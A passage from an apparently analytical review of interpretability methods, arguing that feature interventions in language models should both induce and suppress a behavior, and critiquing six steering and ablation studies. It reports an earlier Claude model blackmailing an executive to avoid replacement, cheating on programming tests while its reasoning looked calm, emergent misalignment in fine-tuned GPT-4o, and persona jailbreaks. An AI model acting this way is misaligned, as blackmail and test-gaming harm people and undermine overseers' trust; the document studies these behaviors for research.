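If the positive push raises the score, the negative push has to lower it. The same is true of any direction with a nonzero slope, including a random one. Removing the direction by projection has a different effect:

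f(h − (h·v)v) ≈ f(h) − (h·v)g

The effect of removing a direction depends on h·v, the amount of the direction the activation carried before the edit. Suppose the score changes by 0.5 logits per unit of the direction, and activations on X₁ carry only 0.1 units. Steering by +10 raises the score by 5 logits and steering by −10 lowers it by 5, but removing the direction lowers it by only 0.05. Steering by −10 would have suggested that the behavior depends on this feature, although the model was barely using it.

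With larger coefficients, the approximation breaks down, and positive and negative pushes may not have opposite effects. Raj built one direction for Llama 2 from sycophancy questions about natural language processing. On held-out questions of the same kind, the negative push cut sycophancy by 13.2 percentage points, but the positive push changed it by −1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Larger negative coefficients can also drive the strength along v below anything the model reaches on ordinary inputs, where the model's behavior may have little to do with the absence of the feature.

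Adding an opposite concept has the same weakness. An experimenter might try to suppress flattery by adding a direction for bluntness. Less flattering replies would show that bluntness can override flattery, but that could happen even if the model never used the proposed flattery feature. To meet the standard, the experimenter has to remove the flattery feature itself.

Researchers usually meet the standard by adding a feature on some inputs and ablating it on others, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues do. However, the two sets of inputs may differ in more than the behavior. If X₀ contains trivia questions and X₁ contains requests for medical advice, a feature might induce a behavior in the trivia questions through one mechanism and support it in the medical requests through another. The experiment would then produce two one-sided findings about different situations. Keeping the topic, length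 and format similar across the sets reduces this risk.

The bidirectional standard permits any edit to the feature. A stricter test swaps the feature's strength between two matched prompts, only one of which produces the behavior. This applies both denoising and noising, using only values the model computed itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a test of this kind, in which the output should follow the swapped activations. The feature's strength must differ between the prompts, because swapping equal values changes nothing, even if the model relies on the feature in both.

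### Precedents in biology

Biologists have long paired such experiments. A neuroscientist can destroy or silence a brain area to see whether a behavior depends on it, or stimulate the area to see whether that triggers the behavior. Mechanistic Validity treats ablation as the counterpart of a lesion, and steering or patching as the counterpart of stimulation.

*Methods matter*, a review of methods for temporarily or permanently disabling brain areas, gives an example from eye movements. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes an animal's eyes jump to a new position, so either area might take part in voluntary eye movements. But permanently destroying one area causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Stimulation alone would not have shown that each area can compensate for the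 loss of the other.

Geneticists do the same with genes. In a loss-of-function experiment they disable a gene, and in a gain-of-function experiment they make it more active or switch it on at an unusual time or place. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, write that geneticists have called genes "necessary" or "sufficient" based on such experiments for about 70 years. Both experiments have to target the same gene. In a third experiment, called a rescue, geneticists put a working copy of the gene back into an animal that lacks it. If the lost function returns, accidental damage elsewhere in the genome probably didn't cause the loss.

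Anderson and Sternberg also explain what gain of function adds, using a car to distinguish permissive from instructive factors. The car stops without gasoline, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, so gasoline is permissive. Pressing the accelerator harder makes the car go faster, so the accelerator is instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by increasing them.

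Some biologists object to calling a gene "necessary and sufficient" for a biological process. According to *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (2018), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue that researchers misapply a condition from formal logic. They usually propose "indispensable and inducing" instead. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square because the two descriptions pick out exactly the same shapes. No gene is equivalent to a biological process in this way. Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition. The bidirectional standard avoids this mostly verbal dispute by referring only to whether an edit induced or suppressed the behavior.

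In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin (2017) raises an objection that a change of vocabulary can't resolve. Gomez-Marin traces the two-sided idea of a cause to Galileo, who held that an effect follows when its cause is present and disappears when the cause is removed. Gomez-Marin argues that when experimenters call a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they have shown only that they can make the cat do so by activating the circuit. They may still not know how or why the cat chases mice without their intervention. They could also have chosen almost anything measurable as "the behavior".

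This objection is sound as a limit on what the tests can show. A pair of successful interventions on a language model doesn't explain how the model computes the feature or what later layers do with it. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention supports the claim that editing a representation changes the behavior under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the researcher has found the mechanism. The objection doesn't justify settling for one intervention, which would explain even less. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited* adds that slightly different experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same neurons. For example, changing the social setting of an experiment might change the state of one brain region, and so change the effect of silencing another region connected to it. For a language model, the choice of X₀ and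 X₁ is part of the setting, so researchers should state it as part of the claim.

### The argument in four premises

The case for requiring both results has four premises:

1. Suppressing a behavior may reflect general damage to the model.
2. Inducing a behavior may depend on a state that the model never reaches by itself.
3. An artifact that produces one of these results rarely produces the other.
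4. A feature that the model uses will produce both.

If all four are true, the standard rejects most artifacts and keeps the real causes. The first three concern the artifacts, and the fourth determines how many real causes the standard would reject by mistake. Redundancy in a model can make the fourth false.

### Suppression and general damage

An ablation can stop a behavior without revealing anything specific about it. Mechanistic Validity compares this with cutting the power line to a factory, which halts production although the line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. The residual stream in a transformer's first layer is a similar bottleneck, because overwriting it disrupts everything the model does.

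The size of the damage also depends on what the experimenter puts in the component's place. Mechanistic Validity gives a worked example of an attention head that helps complete sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit difference by about 2.1, setting it to its average lowers it by about 1.2, and replacing it with the output from a matched prompt with the names swapped lowers it by about 0.8. If the last figure is the fairest estimate of what the head contributes, more than half of the zero-ablation effect comes from giving later layers an input unlike those they normally receive.

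Animal experiments show that a sudden loss can be misleading. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared brief manipulations of brain areas in rats and songbirds with permanent lesions of the same areas. As Anderson and Sternberg note, temporary inactivation can disrupt a behavior that survives a lesion. If an animal can perform the behavior without the area, the area isn't indispensable, and suddenly silencing it must have disturbed something else. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told The Scientist for *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that an acute manipulation can also affect distant parts of the brain. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes a likely mechanism. Cortical neurons are densely connected, so silencing one small group can suppress others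 or cause mixed responses in the surrounding network.

Ablating part of a language model is more like sudden inactivation in an animal than a lesion. Mechanistic Validity makes this point but wrongly describes animals with lesions as unable to adapt. Animals often recover over days or weeks. A language model's weights stay fixed during the run, so it can't adjust except through any backup components that respond immediately. A behavior that disappears after an ablation might have survived if the model had been retrained without the component.

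One objection to the bidirectional standard is that a researcher can rule out general damage without inducing the behavior, by applying the same edit with control directions. If the controls leave the behavior unchanged, disturbance alone can't explain the effect. Raj's study has an unusually thorough set of such controls. It covers 109 steering settings, each a combination of model, behavior, sign and strength, and tests three kinds of control direction in each setting, with 20 directions of each kind.

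The simplest controls are random directions of the same length as the real one. For the next kind, Raj took the pairs of examples used to compute the real direction, swapped the positive and negative labels in each pair with probability one half, and recomputed the average difference. This keeps the data and the procedure but scrambles the concept. For the last kind, Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed the model as much as the real direction did, to within 10%, on 48 prompts about other behaviors. Disturbance was measured by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit.

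The real directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while each kind of control averaged less than half a point. The table shows how often the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, meaning it was larger than all or nearly all of them.

| Control directions | Settings where the real direction won | Lowest and highest share for a single model |
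|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 (96%) | 91% and 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 (72%) | 53% and 96% |
| Random, same disturbance of other prompts | 92 of 109 (84%) | 80% and 91% |

Raj calls the controls matched for disturbance the stronger test, but the real directions lost to shuffled labels more often, probably because shuffling doesn't remove the concept. With 900 pairs, chance might leave 465 labels as they were and swap 435. Averaging then leaves the concept at a thirtieth of its strength, but it also shrinks the differences peculiar to each pair to about a thirtieth. Raj rescales the result to full length, which magnifies both, so a shuffled direction can contain a sizable piece of the real one, pointing forward or backward at random. These two cases cancel, which keeps the average effect near zero, but individual shuffled directions can still be strong, so losing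 to one of them is weak evidence against the real direction.

Raj's controls are an adequate answer to the objection of general disturbance for most of the settings. They needed no new prompts, and the 6,540 extra directions took computing time but little human effort. By contrast, an experimenter who wants to induce and suppress a behavior has to find or write inputs on which it is reliably absent and others on which it is reliably present.

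However, a random vector of matched length is a weak control for an ablation. A random direction accounts on average for 1/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the number of dimensions. In the small Gemma 2 model that is 1/2,304, so projecting out a random direction removes almost nothing and will rarely affect any behavior. Nearly every direction the model uses would therefore pass this test. A fair control should remove about as much of the activation as the real edit does, or disturb unrelated outputs by the same amount, as in Raj's calibrated controls.

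A well-matched random direction can show that an equal amount of disturbance isn't enough to produce the effect, but not whether the ablated feature is specific to the behavior. To test specificity, *Mechanistic Validity* recommends a double dissociation, an idea from neuropsychology. Ablating feature A should impair task X and spare task Y, while ablating feature B should impair Y and spare X. With several features and tasks, the results form a grid in which the large effects should lie on the diagonal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reduces a similar comparison to one number, the effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviors tested. If an ablation affects the target and nine other behaviors equally, its specificity is 0.1.

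The objection succeeds against the premise as people usually state it. Matched controls and tests on other behaviors can rule out general damage without an induction experiment, but they can't separate permissive from instructive factors. For example, a model might decline questions about unknown people only when a feature indicates that the prompt is a question. Ablating that feature would stop the model declining, ablating random directions would not, and behaviors that don't involve questions would be unaffected. Yet raising the feature on an ordinary question would not make the model decline. To show that a feature makes the model decline, and not merely that declining requires it, the researcher has to raise the feature and check whether the model declines.

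### Induction and states the model never reaches

A strong enough intervention can put a model in a state that no prompt produces. Later layers still process that state, and the result may look like the behavior under study. Mechanistic Validity warns about steering effects that appear only at strengths that also degrade unrelated capabilities, and recommends trying at least five strengths.

Raj's results show that steering can have such side effects even when benchmark losses are limited. The study accepted a coefficient only if a cautious estimate of the loss on each of three benchmarks stayed within a set number of percentage points. With a limit of one point, the procedure applied no steering in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behavior and sign. With a limit of three points, it applied steering in 55. On text outside the three benchmarks, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly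 they predict the next token, then rose by 6.6% on average. It rose more when the added vector was longer relative to the residual stream (rank correlation 0.82). Accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by 10.2 points on average, although the individual drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

A model can also be in an unnatural state without visibly losing any ability. In the eye-movement experiments, stimulation showed what a brain area can do, but not whether the area does it when the animal chooses where to look. Gomez-Marin objects to the word "sufficient" for the same reason.

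Suppression helps here because it starts from an ordinary run. If removing a feature makes the behavior disappear, the behavior depended on something already present along that direction. The state after the removal may still be unnatural. In the earlier two-number example, projection ablation set the strength along v to 0, a value neither prompt produced. Suppression results, like induction results, therefore need a check that the edited value falls within the natural range.

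That check also suggests an alternative to requiring suppression, which is to raise the feature only to values it takes on ordinary inputs. If the behavior appears at those values, an impossibly strong feature can't be the explanation. The combination of that value with the rest of the activation might still be unusual, but using matched prompts keeps the difference small. The second premise therefore holds for steering with large coefficients but much less for copying natural values.

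Copying a natural value still doesn't show that the behavior normally depends on the feature. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had found it unnecessary for retrieving a memory, though stimulating it can be enough to trigger retrieval. The review concludes that an area dispensable under one set of conditions may still matter. A researcher who had only stimulated the area would not know that retrieval can proceed without it.

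### Artifacts that produce both results

The third premise matters most because it is the reason two results should be stronger evidence than one result with good controls. Suppose that one in ten irrelevant directions passes the induction test by accident and one in ten passes the suppression test by accident. If the accidents are independent, one in a hundred passes both. If the accidents have the same cause, as many as one in ten may pass both, in which case the second test adds nothing. The value of the standard therefore depends on how different the two tests are.

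General damage to a model often changes a behavior in only one direction. Breaking a model will stop it from writing correct code, but will hardly ever make it write correct code where it couldn't before. With hallucination, the direction is reversed. A model that can no longer recall facts may invent more of them, so a damaging edit could induce hallucination but would be unlikely to suppress it.

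Raj's tests of free-form writing may include a case of this. Each model answered 24 prompts per behavior, and another language model graded the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which edit had produced them. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, averaging 1.35 after the negative push, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 after the positive push. Hallucination scores averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 after a push of either sign. A researcher who had tried only the positive push could have reported a small success at inducing hallucination, but the similar rise after the negative push makes that reading doubtful. In Llama 3.1, positive hallucination steering also produced five replies that never ended, another sign that the steering disturbed the model. Raj ran the control directions only on the two-answer questions, so they could not have exposed this problem.

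The case supports the premise, but the difference is small on an automated grader's scale, and Raj did not check the grades against human ones. It also shows that opposite signs can be informative when the pushes are large. With small pushes, the slope argument applies and the premise is false, because if adding an irrelevant direction raises the score, subtracting it lowers the score. Two results count as separate evidence only if the experimenter obtains the second by a different operation, such as removing the feature, and on inputs where the behavior was already present.

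A subtler error can arise when an intervention changes a mix of features. Anderson and Sternberg point out that geneticists manipulate one gene in both experiments, but neuroscientists usually manipulate a population of neurons. Some of those neurons might trigger the behavior when stimulated, while the behavior depends on others. The population would then pass both tests even though no single neuron did. They note that even for the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies, one could argue that activating one neuron is enough to start feeding but that both must be inhibited to stop it. They recommend describing such neurons as necessary and sufficient "as a population". *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (Wolff and Ölveczky, 2018) likewise warns that causal experiments are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

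The same doubt applies to a direction computed by subtracting averages. One part of it might induce the behavior while the model relies on another. Also, if an experimenter adds the direction at one layer but projects it out at every layer, the two tests involve different internal variables, even though the vector is the same. Making both edits at the same layers and tokens removes this difference, and repeating them on separate parts of the direction can show whether any one part passes both tests.

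## Studies that induce and suppress the same behavior

In six recent studies, researchers both increased and decreased a behavior by changing a language model's internal states. The behaviors range from asking clarifying questions to blackmail. Nearly all of the researchers induced the behavior by adding a vector to the residual stream. Their methods of suppressing it varied more, and how close each study comes to the bidirectional standard depends largely on the suppression method.

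### Adding a direction and removing it

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) ran both tests that the standard requires. It first compared how six chat models respond to requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of language models classified the replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of 100 requests and gave a substantive answer to the other 58.

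Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a difference-of-averages direction between clarifications and answers, from activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 40 of 80. Jalal-Kamali then added this direction at layer 40 while the model replied to the other 50 requests:

| Coefficient α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies asking for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

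The paper summarizes this as driving the behavior from 0% to 86%, but the 0% comes from the strongest negative push. The unedited model asked for clarification 40% of the time, so inducing the behavior raised the rate by 46 percentage points. The strongest pushes were about as long as a typical residual vector at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. The replies stayed fluent and on task even at that strength, but Jalal-Kamali did not try adding a random vector of the same length.

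Jalal-Kamali suppressed the behavior by projecting the direction out at every layer. Requests for clarification fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the two halves, computed a new direction and repeated the test. This time, requests fell from 23 of 50 to 5 of 50. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

The study also reports the paired results that most studies leave out. In the first test, the model stopped asking for clarification on 14 requests and started on 2. In the second, it stopped on 18 and started on none. If the direction counts as present whenever the unedited model asked for clarification, the probability of necessity is 14/21, or 0.67, in the first test and 18/23, or 0.78, in the second. On the other 12 requests across both tests, the model still asked for clarification without the direction, so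 something else must have caused it to ask.

Projecting out a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, but this is a weak control because it removes almost nothing. Jalal-Kamali answers that the random edit did have an effect, since it changed the wording of 42 replies in one test and 44 in the other. But the model always chose its most probable token, so a tiny change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and with it everything that follows. The changed wording therefore doesn't show that the two edits disturbed the model equally. The lopsided counts, especially 18 to 0, are better evidence that the real edit did something specific.

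Both tests used the same kind of request, but Jalal-Kamali added the direction at one layer and removed it at all 80. The suppression test therefore also erased anything that later layers wrote along that direction.

The direction may represent a property of the requests, such as how ambiguous they are, rather than a tendency to ask questions. A probe on a much smaller Llama model predicted which requests would lead to clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the best probe on the 70B model. The small model had not written any of the replies, so its probe could only have been detecting something about the requests themselves. A direction representing ambiguity would also pass both tests if ambiguity makes the model ask.

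### Swapping features between matched prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran the stricter test, which swaps natural values between matched prompts. They had Llama 3.1 8B play the Dictator Game, in which one player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. The two prompts differed only in whether they called the model a "generous decision maker" or a "selfish" one. The model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one.

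The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder latents that separated the two prompts. They kept only those that consistently did so across nine versions of the pair, with different sums of money or synonyms for the key words, and selected the top 2,048. Copying the activations of these latents from the generous prompt into the selfish one increased giving, and copying them in the other direction decreased it.

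Most of this effect came from a minority of the latents. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by whether they were more active on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, or on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Copying the 328 reasoning latents from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Copying the 327 quick-judgment latents lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying a similarly sized random sample of the remaining latents lowered it by 0.6 points.

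The result applies to hundreds of latents as a group, not to any single one. Zhang and colleagues chose latents that distinguish a prompt containing "generous" from one containing "selfish", so the latents may encode the instruction itself. If so, copying them is much like editing that word in the prompt, and the experiment shows how the model follows an instruction to be selfish, but not why it gives away money when nobody has told it how to behave.

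A second experiment addressed this with a neutral prompt. The researchers combined the activation differences of the 655 classified latents into one steering vector, scaled so that a coefficient of 1 adds the full difference between the two original prompts. Positive coefficients increased giving, and negative ones reduced it. But the unedited model already gave away 46.4% under the neutral prompt, close to an equal split, which left little room for an increase.

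In the Trust Game, an investor sends money to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with a steering coefficient of 1 and 2.8% with a coefficient of −1. Steering therefore had large effects in both directions, on a game that wasn't used to choose the latents. But a player might also invest more because it expects a profit.

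The results from the Ultimatum Game raise further doubts about calling the vector "altruism". In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Positive steering raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the responder, whereas an altruistic responder should accept lower offers. A preference for equal splits would explain both this result and those from the other games, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "generous or fairness-oriented".

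To check that the vector did not simply change numerical answers, they steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. The answers barely changed. These puzzles are a lenient control because each has one correct answer, which may be much harder to change by steering than the answer to a question where any number is acceptable.

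### Pushing one vector both ways

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment suppressed giving by subtracting a vector rather than removing it. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, also used subtraction in most of their experiments, but they chose their inputs more carefully. They studied how eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rate the jealousy a short story would provoke, on a scale from 1 to 5. The stories varied whether another person did better than the protagonist (superiority) and whether the protagonist cared about the activity (relevance). In one story, a baseball player who has dreamed of being the star pitcher stays on the bench while a teammate gets the job.

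Shou and Guan added each factor's vector on stories with low jealousy and subtracted it on stories with high jealousy. They kept a story only if the unedited model's rating fell on the expected side of 2.5, which gave them the two sets of inputs that the standard requires.

Both factors moved the ratings in the intended direction. As a control, Shou and Guan extracted a vector for the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, and applied it at the same strength, which had little effect. This control is better than a random direction because the weekday is real information in the same stories and they extracted its vector by the same method.

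The suppression test is weaker. Shou and Guan avoided ablation because a model's backup components might compensate for it, and they used subtraction as an alternative test of necessity. But subtracting a large amount of the factor's direction can lower a rating that doesn't depend on that direction. They projected the direction out in one model, Gemma 3 12B, and the rating clearly dropped, so that model passes both tests. The evidence for the other seven models comes from subtraction.

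Superiority worked slightly better for lowering ratings, and relevance worked slightly better for raising them. Shou and Guan interpret this as a parallel with human psychology, in which superiority triggers jealousy and relevance amplifies it. The rule they used to label the stories predicts only half of this pattern. It assigns a 5 when both factors are present, a 2 when only superiority is, and a 1 otherwise. Starting from a 5, removing superiority lowers the rating by 4 points and removing relevance lowers it by 3, matching the suppression result. But in the three kinds of low-jealousy story, adding superiority raises the rating by 4, 1 or 0 points, while adding relevance raises it by 3, 0 or 0, so superiority should have worked better for raising ratings too. Because the observed differences were slight, they are weak support for a theory about how the models represent jealousy.

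Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then tested whether these vectors affect the model's stated preferences.

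The test used 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 comparisons, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities, using a vector half as long as a typical activation, and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started with the same score as its rival would win about 77% of comparisons after "blissful" steering and about 15% after "hostile" steering.

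These results involve two different vectors, and the researchers removed neither, so the results don't meet the standard for either one. The full set of 35 steering vectors is more informative. Before steering, the researchers measured how strongly each vector's activation on an activity correlated with the model's preference for that activity. These correlations predicted the steering effects well (r = 0.85). General disturbance can't easily explain this, because the researchers applied every vector at the same relative strength, yet some raised preferences and others lowered them, in line with the earlier correlations.

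The 35 vectors are not independent tests, though. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant and accounts for 26% of their variance, so a single direction for pleasantness could be responsible for much of the pattern.

The same study also tested blackmail. In a fictional workplace, the model learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. According to IT Brief Australia, an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports that steering toward "desperate" raised this rate to 72%, and that steering toward "calm" or away from "desperate" reduced it to zero. In this test, the researchers did steer one vector in both directions,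 which raised the rate by 50 percentage points and lowered it by 22, the most the baseline allowed.

Subtracting "desperate" may also have added calm, because vectors for emotions that differ in pleasantness tend to point in opposing directions, and "desperate" is among the words that the "calm" vector makes less likely. Projecting out the "desperate" vector would show whether the 22% depended on desperation or calm overrode whatever was causing it.

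Two other emotion vectors had less orderly effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who tested only the strongest setting and counted only blackmail might have concluded that anger makes the model safer. Reducing "nervous" made the model more likely to blackmail, so this vector appears to restrain the behavior.

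The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve legitimately and counted how often it cheated to pass the tests. Crypto India Magazine reports that the rate rose from roughly 5% to roughly 70% as they steered the model toward desperation, and The Decoder reports that steering toward "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "calm" filled the model's text with capitalized outbursts. When steered toward "desperate", however, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical, so checking the output for signs of emotion would have missed some of that vector's effect.

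### Inducing in one setting and suppressing in another

The best-known result of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it malicious on unrelated topics. After Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers traced this change to a small group of sparse autoencoder latents.

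They compared activations before and after the training on 44 prompts that can elicit malicious answers, averaging the results over nine misaligned models. Out of 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose activation had increased the most. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the strongest that met their 10% limit on incoherent replies. Finally, they selected the ten latents that caused the most misalignment at these strengths.

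The strongest latent in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) was latent 10, called the "toxic persona". In the training data, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it produces answers in the style of a comic villain. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but only partly in the one trained on bad legal information. Steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

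The two tests therefore used the same prompts but different models. Suppression was tested in fine-tuned models because the original GPT-4o had little misalignment to suppress. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the latent may have different effects in those models than in the original. The experiments show that the latent can produce misalignment in one model and that pushing against it reduces misalignment in others, but they don't show both effects in the same model.

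Persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without the usual restrictions, activate latent 10 strongly and might allow both tests in the original model. If subtracting the latent's contribution on these prompts made the model behave normally again, the misalignment would have appeared and disappeared without any change to the weights.

The suppression result is less vulnerable to selection effects than the induction result. The best of 1,000 candidate latents will tend to look better at inducing misalignment than they are, especially when the researchers select and score them on the same 44 prompts. The researchers filtered the latents by how much misalignment each one caused, and then found that the ten that remained could also reduce it. Filtering for induction did not guarantee this, although the first step had made it more likely by choosing latents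 that fine-tuning had made more active.

Wang and colleagues subtracted latent 10's vector on every token, although only 64 latents are active on any given token. Where latent 10 was inactive, the subtraction had nothing to remove and instead pushed the model in the opposite direction. They also set the size of the subtraction by how large it could be before the model became incoherent, not by how much fine-tuning had raised the latent. Subtracting exactly that increase would more closely test whether it caused the misalignment.

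Other results in the paper show that the latent is only a partial cause. When 5% of the training data was bad, the latent's activation rose substantially, but not enough to raise the misalignment score above 0%. Some models trained on answers written by people gave misaligned replies even though the latent was not very active, so misalignment can also arise without it, but many of those replies were barely coherent. Steering with latent 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. "Misalignment" here covers several behaviors, and no single latent reproduced the mix found in any fine-tuned model.

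*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* compares a single model, Gemma 2 9B, across languages. The model solves mathematics problems more often in English than in Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. For each of these weaker languages, the researchers selected latents that appeared when the model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in the weaker language. The table shows the change in accuracy on 311 problems, in percentage points, when they added these latents in the weaker language or suppressed them in English.

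| Edit | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add selected latents in this language | +1.0 | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Add random latents in this language | −0.4 | −2.4 | +4.1 |
| Subtract selected latents in this language | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Suppress this language's selected latents in English | −2.9 | −6.8 | −4.8 |
| Suppress random latents in English | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.4 |

In Vietnamese, the random latents improved accuracy more than the selected ones did, although the researchers conclude that the random controls failed to reproduce either effect. The gain in Thai was three problems out of 311. Only the Korean result shows a clear advantage for the selected latents, and the improvement there was only ten problems. The English results are more convincing, because suppressing the Korean and Vietnamese sets did roughly three and a half times as much damage as suppressing random latents.

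The third row of the table is the closest the study comes to testing both directions in one language. In all three languages, adding the selected latents raised accuracy and subtracting them lowered it. But with the latents subtracted, the model solved only four to six fewer problems, and in Korean, adding random latents lowered accuracy more. Since almost any disturbance can make a model worse at mathematics, an effect this small is not good evidence that reasoning in these languages depends on the selected latents.

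### The designs compared

Of these studies, Jalal-Kamali's comes closest to adding and removing the same direction on the same inputs, and only Zhang and colleagues' swap inserts natural values both to induce the behavior and to suppress it.

| Study and behavior | Model and inputs | How they induced it | How they suppressed it | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali: asking for clarification | Llama 3.3 70B, same kind of request for both tests | Added a direction at one layer (40% to 86%) | Projected it out at every layer (42% to 18%, and 46% to 10%) | Random direction, for removal only |
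| Zhang and colleagues: giving in the Dictator Game | Llama 3.1 8B, prompts differing in one word | Copied latents from the generous prompt | Copied latents from the selfish prompt (10.3 points less for the "reasoning" group) | Equal number of other latents |
| Zhang and colleagues: investing in the Trust Game | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral prompt | Added a vector (16.4% to 43.2%) | Subtracted it (16.4% to 2.8%) | Three arithmetic puzzles |
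| Shou and Guan: jealousy ratings | Eight models, separate low-jealousy and high-jealousy stories | Added a factor's vector | Subtracted it, and also projected it out in Gemma 3 12B | Weekday vector |
| Sofroniew and colleagues: preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64 activities | Added "blissful" (+212 Elo) | Added "hostile" (−303 Elo) | Unsteered activities, 33 other emotion vectors |
| Sofroniew and colleagues: blackmail | Earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, workplace scenario | Added "desperate" (22% to 72%) | Subtracted "desperate" or added "calm" (22% to 0%) | Other emotion vectors |
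| Wang and colleagues: misaligned answers | GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, same 44 prompts | Added latent 10 in the original model | Subtracted it in the fine-tuned models | Other candidate latents, 10% limit on incoherent replies |
| *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*: solving mathematics problems | Gemma 2 9B, 311 problems in four languages | Added latents in Thai, Korean and Vietnamese | Suppressed them in English | Random latents, in both tests |

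## Why one direction can succeed when the other fails

The case for the bidirectional standard depends on the assumption that if a model uses a feature to produce a behavior, raising the feature will induce the behavior and removing it will suppress the behavior. This assumption can fail in at least six ways. In each case the feature affects the behavior, but one of the two experiments has little or no effect. An irrelevant feature would give the same result in that experiment, so a researcher who explains the result in one of these six ways needs separate evidence for the explanation.

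### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets later layers respond. The total effect should be at least as large, because losing a layer can also disrupt later steps, but it was usually smaller. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a component that adds 2 logits appears to be worth only 0.6:

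2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6

Two changes contributed to this self-repair. A later attention layer acted as a backup, adding more to the answer than it normally does. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, which the researchers call erasure, but after the ablation they lowered it less.

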